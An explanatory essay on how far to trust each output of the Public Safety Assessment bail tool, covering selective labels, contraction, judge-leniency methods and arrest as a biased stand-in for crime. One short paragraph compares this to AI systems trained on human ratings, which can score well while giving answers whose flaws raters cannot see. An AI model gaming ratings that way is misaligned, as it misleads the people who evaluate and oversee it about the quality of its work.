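# Trusting model outputs in proportion to how observable their targets are

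## One bail report, three predictions, and the question they raise

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that US courts consult when setting the terms for releasing a person awaiting trial. It uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and past record to make three predictions: whether the person will miss a court date (failure to appear, or FTA), be arrested for a new offense, and be arrested for a new violent offense. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, developed the tool in 2013. According to *The Public Safety Assessment*, a research summary from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the program that helps courts adopt the tool, the original data covered about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and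 Chen, 2025) describes the PSA as the most widely used tool of its kind, with hundreds of localities in at least 26 states using it, partly because it is free and needs no interview.

A court sees for itself when a defendant misses a hearing. It learns of new crime mostly through the police, who hear about some offenses and make arrests for fewer. Should that difference affect how much a judge relies on each prediction? The same question arises for any system that predicts several things at once, and the PSA is convenient for studying it because its formula is public and short.

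### How the PSA computes its scores

Staff take all nine facts from official records. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) excludes juvenile history and anything the person says in an interview. Each fact adds points to one or more of the three outputs, and the number of points depends on how strongly the fact was associated with that outcome in past cases. The table gives the points from the same organization's leaflet, *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The table has eleven rows because two of them combine other factors.

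| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
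| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court dates in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A second set of rules converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. For failure to appear, 3 or 4 points give a score of 4, and only the maximum of 7 points gives a 6. For new arrest, 7 or 8 points give a 5, and 9 or more give a 6. The violent-arrest total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is yes at 4 points or more.

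Suppose police have booked a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year, and his record is otherwise clean. He gets 4 points toward failure to appear, for a score of 4: 1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. He gets 7 points toward new arrest, for a score of 5: 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. He gets 2 points toward violent arrest, 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction, which leaves him two short of the flag.

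Small changes in the facts can affect the outputs separately. Without the pending charge, his new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 3, while his failure-to-appear score would stay at 4. If the charge had been an assault that his county lists as violent, he would have 4 points on the third scale and receive the flag, but the other two scores would not change.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) also keeps the outputs separate by forbidding courts to combine the three into one score. A sample of the report a judge might see, from the same organization, lists a failure-to-appear score of 1 with a success rate of 89% next to a new-arrest score of 2 with a success rate of 85%. The two percentages look like the same kind of number, and the report doesn't indicate that one might rest on a better view of the facts than the other. The job of putting them together falls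 to the judge or to a local table that turns scores into release conditions.

### What the scores are predictions of

Three terms help describe what could differ between those two percentages. The *target* is what somebody wants to know or bring about, such as whether a released person commits a crime. The *label* is the recorded value developers use to train and test a model, such as whether police arrested that person. A *proxy* is a label that stands in for a target it does not fully match.

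The PSA's own documents first described one of its outputs as new crime and later as new arrest. The developer's formula sheet, Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), describes the tool as predicting "the likelihood that an individual will commit a new crime" and calls the second output "new criminal activity." The 2020 leaflet lists the same factors and points but calls that output "new criminal arrest." The abbreviation, NCA, is also unchanged. The output is now named after the label (arrest) rather than the target (crime), which more accurately describes what the formula can predict.

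The scoring manual defines the labels in detail. A failure to appear is a hearing missed before the case ends, if the court responded with a warrant, a summons or something similar. A new arrest is any arrest, during release, for an offense that could carry jail time. Citations and summonses count even if the person isn't taken to jail. A new arrest counts as violent if the offense is on a list that each jurisdiction draws up for itself.

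A target's *observability* is how directly the data show it, and it has two parts. *Coverage* is the share and kind of cases that have a label. *Fidelity* is how closely those labels match the target. The validation in Pennington County, South Dakota, has problems with both.

Zottola and colleagues started with 20,326 cases from June 2018 to December 2021 and could use 4,570 of them, or 22%. The largest group they excluded was 8,320 cases that were still open. They also excluded 2,956 cases in which a judge had set bail but the data did not show whether the person had paid it and gone home, and 1,568 cases with missing bond information. The remaining cases involved people whom the court had released on their own promise to return. The data therefore have a coverage problem, and the excluded cases were not a random sample.

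The fidelity problem is less obvious. County staff recorded only the first thing that went wrong in each case, and their system would not accept both a missed date and an arrest for the same person. A man who is arrested in his second week of release and skips a hearing in his third month therefore counts as having appeared. Likewise, someone who skips a hearing first and is arrested later counts as having no new arrest. Staff recorded a missed date in 1,700 cases and a new arrest in 1,697. Those arrest cases make up well over half of the 2,870 that count as successful court appearances, and nobody recorded what happened at their later hearings.

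### How accurate the scores are

Evaluators usually report the accuracy of such scores as an AUC, short for "area under the curve." The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

In Pennington County, the AUC was .55 for failure to appear, which Zottola and colleagues rated poor, and .63 for new arrest, which they rated fair. They gave no figure for violent arrest because the county had not recorded that outcome consistently. For failure to appear, the AUC was .64 for white people and .48 for Native American people, slightly below the .50 expected by chance. Zottola and colleagues advised the county to stop using the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions.

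Some of that weakness may come from the label. People whom an early arrest moved into the "appeared" group will often have had high failure-to-appear scores, because pending charges, convictions and past missed dates raise both scales. Mixing them with people who did come to court would lower the AUC, though no one can tell from the county's data by how much.

In two other recent validations, *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) tested the tool in Multnomah County, Oregon, and *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested it on felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico.

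| Validation | Cases | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violent-arrest flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zottola and colleagues, Pennington County | 4,570 | .55 | .63 | none |
| Lovins and Magnuson, Multnomah County | 7,077 | .63 | .66 | .52 |
| Severson and colleagues, New Mexico | 10,872 | .71 | .68 | .58 |

The flag comes last in both Multnomah County and New Mexico, but not everywhere. In a list of earlier validations that Zottola and colleagues compiled, San Francisco and Pierce County, Washington, have a "good" rating for violent arrest and only "fair" for the other two outcomes. The flag's form partly explains the low figures in the table, as Severson and colleagues note. In Multnomah County 93% of people had no flag, so most pairs in the AUC calculation are ties, and a tie contributes only half a point. The flag is too coarse to rank individuals well, but it did separate groups: 10.1%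 of flagged people had a new violent arrest, against 5.8% of the others.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. The AUC for new arrest is higher than the AUC for failure to appear in two places and lower in the third. This ranking is much more likely to reflect local records and local people than how well the courts can observe each target. Otherwise, New Mexico's courts would have to observe missed hearings better than crime, and South Dakota's the reverse. The labels also differ from place to place. Multnomah County counts an arrest only if it led to a jail booking, so its results omit citations, which the scoring manual would include. New Mexico counts any new arrest or criminal charge.

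### Why accuracy cannot settle which score to trust

Each of these figures measures how well a score predicts its own label. An AUC of .66 for new arrest means that the score ranks people fairly well by whether police later booked them. The AUC would be the same whether bookings tracked crime closely or hardly at all.

A score can predict arrest well even if it predicts crime no better than chance. Suppose, for example, that a court releases 100 people from each of two neighborhoods, and 20 in each go on to commit a crime. Police patrol the first neighborhood heavily and arrest 10 of its 20 offenders, but they arrest only 2 in the second. A score that simply ranks everyone from the first neighborhood above everyone from the second has an AUC of exactly .5 for crime, because both neighborhoods have the same share of offenders. Its AUC for arrest is .68, which would count as good on the scale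 that Zottola and colleagues use and matches the best new-arrest figure in the table above.

A very high AUC against arrests would be some evidence that a score predicts crime. In the same example, a score that picked out all 40 offenders without a mistake would reach .93. But real scores have AUCs between .6 and .7, and an evaluator who has only the arrest records cannot tell whether a score with an AUC of .68 tracks offending or patrols.

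Severson and colleagues looked up cases by hand and compared the outcomes with those in the state's database. The two agreed in 99% of cases on failure to appear, 92.7% on new arrest and 95.7% on new violent arrest. This is a useful check on clerical error, and it suggests that the failure-to-appear label has the least. But it compares one official record with another, and better record-keeping can't correct for offenses that are missing from both because they never led to an arrest or a charge.

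An arrest matters to a judge mainly as a sign that somebody has broken the law or come to harm, so a new arrest is an imperfect label for what the court wants to predict. The developer's original wording also suggests that the tool's makers had crime in mind. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research comes close to treating arrest itself as the target when it describes community safety as a low likelihood of rearrest. On that view, the label matches the target almost by definition. For missed hearings, the label is probably closer to the target, since the court schedules the hearing, sees who comes and records the result.

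Counties already give the three outputs different weight. Multnomah County keeps the violence flag out of the reports that go to judges, and Pennington County's evaluators want the failure-to-appear score out of decisions on release conditions. Both positions rest on the AUC, which measures how well a score predicts its label. Weights could instead depend on how closely the label matches the target, and this can lead to the opposite ranking. In Pennington County, the failure-to-appear score has the lower AUC, but its target is the one a court can, in principle, observe directly. The question is whether the three outputs should carry different weight because their targets are observable to different degrees, and if so, how to set the weights.

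The same question arises for AI systems trained on human ratings, because raters can see some qualities of an answer, such as its tone, far better than others, such as whether its claims are true. The ratings are the labels, so a system that learns to earn high ratings will score well even if its answers are bad in ways that raters struggle to see.

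## Outcomes that are seen only for some people

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have skipped a hearing or committed a new crime. These outcome labels are *selective*, meaning they exist only for cases in which an earlier decision let someone see the outcome. Lenders likewise learn about repayment only from applicants who got a loan. In medicine, only patients whom doctors send for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis, a problem researchers have long studied as "verification bias," according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

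An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could show which. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes hidden labels like this from labels that exist only if the decision goes one way. Bail involves the second kind, because a detained defendant had no chance to skip a hearing and nobody can find out later whether they would have.

### What released defendants reveal about the rest

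Let X be the recorded facts about a defendant, such as the nine that the PSA uses. Let Y be 1 if the person would miss a court date if released and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the judge releases the person and 0 if not. The data contain Y only for people who were released (D = 1).

A model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the risk among people with a given record *whom judges released*. A judge who consults the score needs P(Y | X), the risk among everyone with that record. The two can differ if judges base release decisions on information missing from the data.

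Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. In 60 of the cases, a relative comes to the bail hearing and promises to get the defendant to court, and 6 of those 60 would miss a court date if released. Nobody comes for the other 40, and 20 of them would miss a court date if released. The true risk for this record is therefore 26%. The judge sees whether a relative came, but nobody records it. The judge releases all 60 defendants who have a relative present and 20 of the 40 who don't. Of these 80 people, 6 + 10 = 16 miss a court date, which is 20%.

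A model trained on the released group will give everyone with this record a risk of 20%. If the court relied on that figure and released all 100, there would be 26 missed dates instead of the expected 20. More cases of the same kind would not help, since even a million of them would give the same 20%. The gap would close only if the judge's choice were unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record. For example, if the judge ignored the relatives and released 80 of the 100 by lot, about 26% of those released would miss their dates.

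Defendants with certain kinds of record are never released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people facing a murder charge may be ineligible for pretrial release. The usual statistical corrections give extra weight to labeled cases that resemble the unlabeled ones, so they work only if every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the model's estimate for that kind is extrapolated from people with different records.

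De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling such gaps by using the experts' decision as the label when nearly all experts who see a certain kind of case decide it the same way. They tried this on 83,311 calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learn only for investigated calls whether the child later went into care. On the real data the change made no difference to measured accuracy, probably because staff confidently dismissed few calls. The researchers then replaced some of the labels with artificial ones, so that the staff's confident dismissals were correct. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal this. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the experts being right, since a model trained this way also learns any prejudice they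 all share.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces contraction, a method for comparing a model with human judges without guessing what any detained person would have done. The method relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss one. An evaluator removes the 10 people with the highest model-predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, as though the court had detained them too. That leaves 80, the same number as the strict judge released. If 7 of the 10 had missed a date, 11 missed dates remain, compared with the strict judge's 14, so the model chose the extra detentions better. If only 3 had missed one, 15 remain and the strict judge did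 better.

Contraction works because it only changes releases to detentions, and the outcomes of released people are already on file. If the court had detained someone it released, that person's missed court dates would drop out of the count. The opposite change would require knowing what a detained person would have done on release, which nobody knows.

The method needs judges whose release rates differ but whose caseloads are alike, which requires random assignment or something close to it. The 80 people left at the end were chosen first by the lenient judge and then by the model. If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting risk from facts outside the record, part of the success is due to them rather than the model.

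Contraction also cannot evaluate release rates above that of the most lenient judge, which is 90% in this example. It has no data on what would happen if the people whom that judge detained were released, which a court hoping to shrink its jail population would want to know.

### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), an overlapping team, applied the idea to a large court system. They started with all arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Dropping cases that never reached a release decision left 758,027 defendants. They set aside 203,338 of these for a final test and worked with the other 554,689, of whom judges had released 73.6%. Of those released, 15.2% missed a court date and 25.8% were arrested again.

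The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, past record and age, but not race. Among released defendants, it had an AUC of .707.

The study's headline results are reductions in "crime," which is defined in a footnote as failure to appear for the New York data. Under state law, judges there could consider only the risk of flight, so the researchers trained the model on missed court dates and used "crime" as shorthand. In the abstract of the journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report "crime reductions up to 24.7% with no change in jailing rates." This means up to about a quarter fewer missed court dates, but a reader who has seen only the abstract could easily take it to mean a quarter less offending.

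The model and the judges disagreed most about the riskiest people. The model predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% would miss a court date. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those they released missed one.

This might only mean that judges are reluctant to jail people. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction. They compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, where cases appeared to be assigned at random, and sorted them into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The table compares the stricter fifths with the most lenient one.

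| Judges | Extra people detained (percentage points) | Fall in missed dates | Fall if the model had chosen the same number | Extra detention the model needs to match the judges' fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

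The extra people whom strict judges detained came from across the range of risk. If these judges merely had a lower tolerance for risk, they would have detained the riskiest people whom lenient judges released. The second group of judges could have drawn all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the lenient judges were simply better at reading people. They trained a separate model on the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used it to predict outcomes for those released by stricter judges. The predictions matched the actual outcomes. If the lenient judges had been better at judging risk, the model would have underestimated the risk of the other judges' releases, because the defendants the lenient judges released would have done better than their records suggested.

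The 24.7% comes from a more ambitious exercise, in which the model ranks every defendant and decides all the releases. Some of the people it would release had been jailed, so the researchers had to fill in their outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records. This substitutes P(Y | X, D = 1) for P(Y | X), which gave 20% instead of 26% in the example of the relatives. On that basis, the share of all defendants who miss court falls from 11.3% to 8.5% with no change in the number detained, or the court could detain 41.9% fewer people with no rise in missed dates.

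To test how much the result depends on the filled-in outcomes, the researchers raised the assumed risk of people whom the model would release beyond the most lenient judges' rate. With double the predicted risk, the reduction is still 21.2%. In the worst case, where all of those people miss court, the paper puts the reduction at 14.4%, but the rates it prints (10.49% of defendants missing court, against 11.34% under the judges) imply only about 7.5%. Some gain remains under either figure, mainly because most of it comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. The contraction results are more reliable because they don't use filled-in outcomes. All these figures also assume that judges would follow every recommendation, which nobody tested.

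The researchers repeated the exercise on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. This time the model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The combined outcome fell by 18.8% at the same release rate.

### Going past the most lenient judge

Later work tries to estimate outcomes that contraction cannot. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If defendants were randomly assigned to judges, the average risk among those this judge released would be close to the average for all defendants. Such a judge may not exist, but researchers can estimate that average by measuring how risk among released defendants changes from strict judges to lenient ones and extending the trend to a release rate of 100%.

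In the example of the 100 defendants with identical records, the first judge released 80, and 20% of those missed court. Suppose a more lenient judge gets 100 defendants just like them and releases all 60 who have a relative present and 30 of the 40 who don't. Then 6 + 15 = 21 of the 90 people released miss court, or 23.3%. If we plot each judge's missed-court rate against their release rate, a straight line through the two points reaches 26.7% at full release, close to the true 26%. With real data, the estimate depends partly on whether the analyst draws a line or a curve, and that choice matters more the further the most lenient judge is from releasing everyone.

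Arnold and colleagues used the method on New York cases to compare white and Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested if released. This comparison could not be made directly from data on released people. An algorithm without access to race recommended release for the white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for the Black defendants.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction heuristic and set out more formally what a court can learn from judges who disagree. They treat the assignment of a judge as an *instrumental variable*: something that affects who gets released but has no other connection to the outcome. If Z is the judge, then under certain conditions

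P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities move together. With two judges the formula becomes simple. It divides the extra missed dates under the lenient judge by the extra releases.

In the example, the formula gives (21 − 16) / (90 − 80), or 50%, which is nearly double the true risk. The two judges disagreed only about defendants without a relative present, so the formula gives the risk for those defendants, not for all hundred. It would be right for all hundred if the unrecorded facts that make judges disagree about a person were unrelated, on average, to that person's risk. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for most uses. In bail decisions, for example, judges are likely to disagree most about people who look risky.

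Without the assumption, the data still give a range for the risk. The lenient judge saw 21 missed dates and left 10 people unlabeled. If none of the 10 would have missed court, the risk for this record is 21%, and if all of them would have, it is 31%. A model's estimate of 20% falls below this range, so it is too low. Chen and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for the general case and train classifiers to do well in the worst case within them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly finds that the data yield bounds rather than a single answer if the judge sees more than the recorded facts.

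### The same people are missing for every outcome

In the New York data, the 408,283 released defendants have labels for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, while the 146,406 detained defendants have none of these labels. The court observes missed hearings directly, but only for defendants who have been released. Coverage alone therefore gives a judge no reason to trust one of the bail report's outputs over another, such as the failure-to-appear score over the new-arrest score.

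However, outcomes with equal coverage can have different errors. Suppose that, in the example, the rearrest rate would be 25% whether or not a relative came to the hearing. The first judge's 80 released defendants would then give the correct rearrest rate, but their rate of missed dates would still be six points too low. The error is largest for the outcome that judges' private knowledge helps them predict. Strong enough selection can even reverse a model's ranking of people. New York's law directed judges toward flight risk. If they were good at judging it from facts outside the record, selection would distort the failure-to-appear score more than the arrest scores, even though failure to appear is easier to observe.

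Kleinberg and colleagues found little sign that New York's judges had such a skill. They trained a model to imitate the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone, then let it choose the extra detentions. The model outperformed the judges, matching the second group's 9.9% fall in missed dates with 4.7 points of extra detention where the judges had used 6.6. Whatever the judges added to the recorded facts seems to have been mostly noise, and such noise does not bias a model much. This is reassuring about the New York labels, but less so about labels from places where judges have longer hearings or know the defendants.

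The study also shows what a court would lose by relying only on the output with the most visible target. Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on different outcomes and simulated how using each model would affect all of the outcomes, with the release rate held at the judges' level. The table gives the reduction in each outcome compared with the judges' decisions. Every outcome except the one in the first column is measured by arrests.

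| Model trained to predict | Missed court dates | Any new arrest | Violent arrest | Arrest for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | 24.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Any new arrest | 15.0% | 17.7% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Violent arrest | 2.5% | 9.1% | 43.2% | 57.2% |
| Murder, rape or robbery | 3.4% | 8.4% | 42.8% | 57.3% |

Training on missed court dates also lowered the rates of the other outcomes, because these outcomes tend to occur in the same people. Among released defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk for missing court, 62.7% were arrested again, compared with about 26% of all released defendants. A failure-to-appear score alone would still give a court some protection against violence.

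The model trained on missed court dates cut arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, while the model trained on those arrests cut them by 57.3%. Discarding the second model because its target is harder to observe would give up more than three-quarters of the possible reduction, as measured by arrests. The loss in the other direction is just as steep, since the model trained on these serious crimes hardly reduced missed court dates. Detention hides every outcome for the same people, so an argument for discounting the arrest scores has to rest on how accurately the arrest labels record crime.

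### When a model's own decisions remove the labels

So far human judges have decided who gets a label, and researchers have used the judges' disagreements to learn about the people without one. An organization that follows a model with a fixed cutoff loses that variation. A lender that does this refuses everyone below the cutoff, never learns whether they would have repaid, and trains its next model only on the applicants it accepted.

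*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) shows how badly things can go when outcomes are seen only for some people. It builds on theory about models that change the population they make predictions about, for instance because applicants alter their behavior to get a loan. Earlier results showed that if people respond mildly enough, a lender who keeps retraining on fresh data will settle on a stable model. Those results assume that the lender sees everyone's outcome.

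The paper's counterexample uses only two types of applicant, with 90% type A and 10% type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which ranges from zero to some maximum. At zero, the model scores both types alike, and higher numbers favor type B more. If the lender had repayment results for everyone, retraining would set the number to zero, because any increase lowers the scores of the 90%. But if the number starts slightly above zero, type A falls below the cutoff, so the lender sees results only for type B. All of them repay, and retraining on those results pushes the number to its maximum. The lender then gives its lowest scores to 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its records show no defaults. The applicants in this example don't respond to the model, so the missing labels alone cause the failure.

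Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to retrain. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, then trains the model against the worst case within those limits. The limits come from similar people whom earlier models accepted. If applicants with nearly the same record repaid 70% of the time, and the chance of repayment changes only gradually between similar records, the rejected applicant's chance can't be far from 70%. In a simulated loan market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method performed almost as well as retraining with every label available. Its final model was also closer to the one trained with every label than the model retrained on accepted applicants alone was.

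The method needs a figure for how gradually repayment changes, but data on accepted applicants can't provide it for people on the other side of the cutoff. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied this figure themselves. In a further test, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, which amounts to getting the missing labels by making a few loans that the model would have refused.

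A similar loop could affect a bail report and how a court weights its outputs. Suppose a court detains everyone with the violent-arrest flag and ignores the failure-to-appear score. Detention prevents the court from observing any of a person's outcomes, so it could not test the flag on anyone who has it. It could still test the failure-to-appear score, because it would release people at every level from 1 to 6. The more a court relies on an output, the less it can later learn about whether that reliance was justified. Few courts would release flagged defendants at random to fill the gap. Differences in leniency between judges already provide some of the missing evidence by accident, and a court that bound all its judges to one table of scores and release conditions would lose it.

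## Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Even if a court released everyone, arrest records would be an imperfect guide to who committed a crime. Police never arrest many of the people who offend, and they sometimes arrest people who did nothing. Both are *measurement error*, a difference between label and target. How much these errors distort a score depends on how common they are and, even more, on whether they are equally common for everyone.

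### From recorded rates to true rates

Let p be the share of a group who commit a crime during release. Let d be the *detection rate*, the share of those offenders whom police arrest, and let f be the *false-record rate*, the share of non-offenders who end up with an arrest anyway. The recorded arrest rate r is then

r = d × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (d − f) × p.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by (d − f) gives the correction:

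p = (r − f) / (d − f).

The true rate is the difference between the recorded rate and the false-record rate, divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-record rate. If police were as likely to arrest non-offenders as offenders, arrests would carry no information about crime, and the formula would divide by zero.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups offend, and police arrest 40% of the offenders in the first group, 60% in the second, and nobody who is innocent. The arrest rates are then 0.20 and 0.30. If a model scores everyone at their group's arrest rate, a court that detains people with scores above 0.25 will jail the whole second group and release the whole first. Dividing each group's arrest rate by the share of its offenders who are arrested gives the same offending rate for both groups (0.20 / 0.40 = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5).

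Wrongful arrests make little difference in this example. If police also arrest 2% of the non-offenders, the recorded rates rise to 0.21 and 0.31. Wrongful arrests matter much more when the crime is rare. If 5% of a group offend, and police arrest 40% of offenders and 2% of non-offenders, they make 20 correct arrests and 19 wrongful ones per 1,000 people. Wrongful arrests are therefore a bigger worry for a violent-arrest score than for a score that covers every offense.

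When d and f are the same for everyone, the error doesn't depend on who the person is. The recorded rate then rises with the true rate, so a model trained on arrests gets the level of risk wrong but can still rank people correctly. Error is *differential* when its rate varies between groups or with the model's inputs, and then the ranking can be wrong too. In the example, someone in the first group with a 60% chance of offending has a 24% chance of arrest, while someone in the second group with a 45% chance of offending has a 27% chance of arrest and so gets the higher score.

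The correction would fix this, but it requires the detection rates, which nobody can work out from arrest records. An analyst who guessed 50% for both groups would estimate true rates of 0.40 and 0.60, so the second group would still look 1.5 times as risky as the first.

### Are arrests for violence a cleaner label?

Some evaluators try to avoid the problem by testing risk tools only on arrests for violent crime, for three main reasons. First, the racial makeup of violent offenders reported in victim surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Second, earlier studies of offenses known to police found lower arrest rates for Black offenders than for white ones, so harsher enforcement doesn't seem to explain why Black people make up a large share of these arrests. Third, police have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

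Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using data from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police agencies send the FBI details of each incident they know about. The data covered 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that reported all their crime this way. To simplify the comparison, they included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, which left about 3.5 million incidents. The table gives the share that led to an arrest.

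| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Most of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those by white offenders. Across the state, the arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders. Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. The arrest rate there was 20%, compared with 43% in the rest of the state.

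Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into less serious crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in record-keeping could also be responsible, because an agency that leaves out incidents without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime.

The researchers also fitted a regression for each offense to estimate how race relates to arrest after accounting for the circumstances of the crime and the police agency. The remaining differences were close to zero for assault, but for robbery the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders. These estimates changed with the set of crimes used. White offenders tended to have higher arrest rates when the victim was white, and this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers conclude that a single figure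 for the "effect" of race would be misleading.

These results weaken the case for treating violent arrests as a clean label. The match between victim surveys and arrest data shows at most that detection rates are similar *on average* for Black and white offenders, and that isn't enough for scoring individuals' risk. A model trained on arrest data from all of Tennessee would underestimate risk for the kinds of people more common in Memphis, and for people whose likely offense is rape, which leads to arrest far less often than aggravated assault does.

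Violent arrests may still measure crime more accurately than arrests in general, because they leave out drug arrests. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The PSA's new-arrest output counts both drug offenses and assaults, so it may mix errors that run in opposite directions. Whether they cancel out depends on the local mix of crime and policing.

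The police data also cover only crimes that police know about. According to the national victim survey, victims reported about 40% of violent crimes to police in 2019. If police hear of 40% of assaults and make an arrest in half of those, they make an arrest in about 20% of all assaults.

Even that figure differs from d in the formula, which is the chance that police arrest an offender at least once during release. Someone who commits ten offenses, each with a 10% chance of arrest, has a 65% chance of at least one arrest. To calculate d, an analyst would need to know how often people offend, which cannot be learned from the FBI data because they don't identify individual offenders.

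### How little error can overturn a finding

The 2020 paper examines how much hidden crime it would take to reverse a conclusion about fairness. Its main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, as high risk more often than it did white defendants. Critics, who like ProPublica used arrests as the outcome, replied that the tool was *calibrated*, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate.

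Fogliato and colleagues supposed that some white defendants had committed new crimes without being caught. They call these people hidden recidivists, and α is their share of all white defendants. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no wrongful arrests and that police had caught every Black defendant who reoffended, so α stands for the *extra* crime missed among white defendants. In the two-group example, the first group's recorded rate would be 0.30 instead of 0.20 if police were as effective there as in the second, so α is 0.10.

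COMPAS could fail a standard calibration test with an α of 0.04, depending on which white defendants were the hidden recidivists. With an α of 0.07, it would fail whoever they were. Another test checks each score level separately. Twenty hidden recidivists were enough for COMPAS to fail that test if they all had a score of 8, but it took 30 when the number hidden at any one level was limited.

If α were 0.12, white and Black defendants would have the same true rate of reoffending. At that value, the disparities ProPublica reported grew for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists across the scores, although a popular explanation attributes them to different rates of reoffending, which suggests they would disappear.

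The same uncertainty affects accuracy. COMPAS had an AUC of about .69 for arrest among white defendants. Its AUC for crime could be anywhere from .63 to .76 with an α of 0.05, and from .51 (barely better than guessing) to .84 with an α of 0.12.

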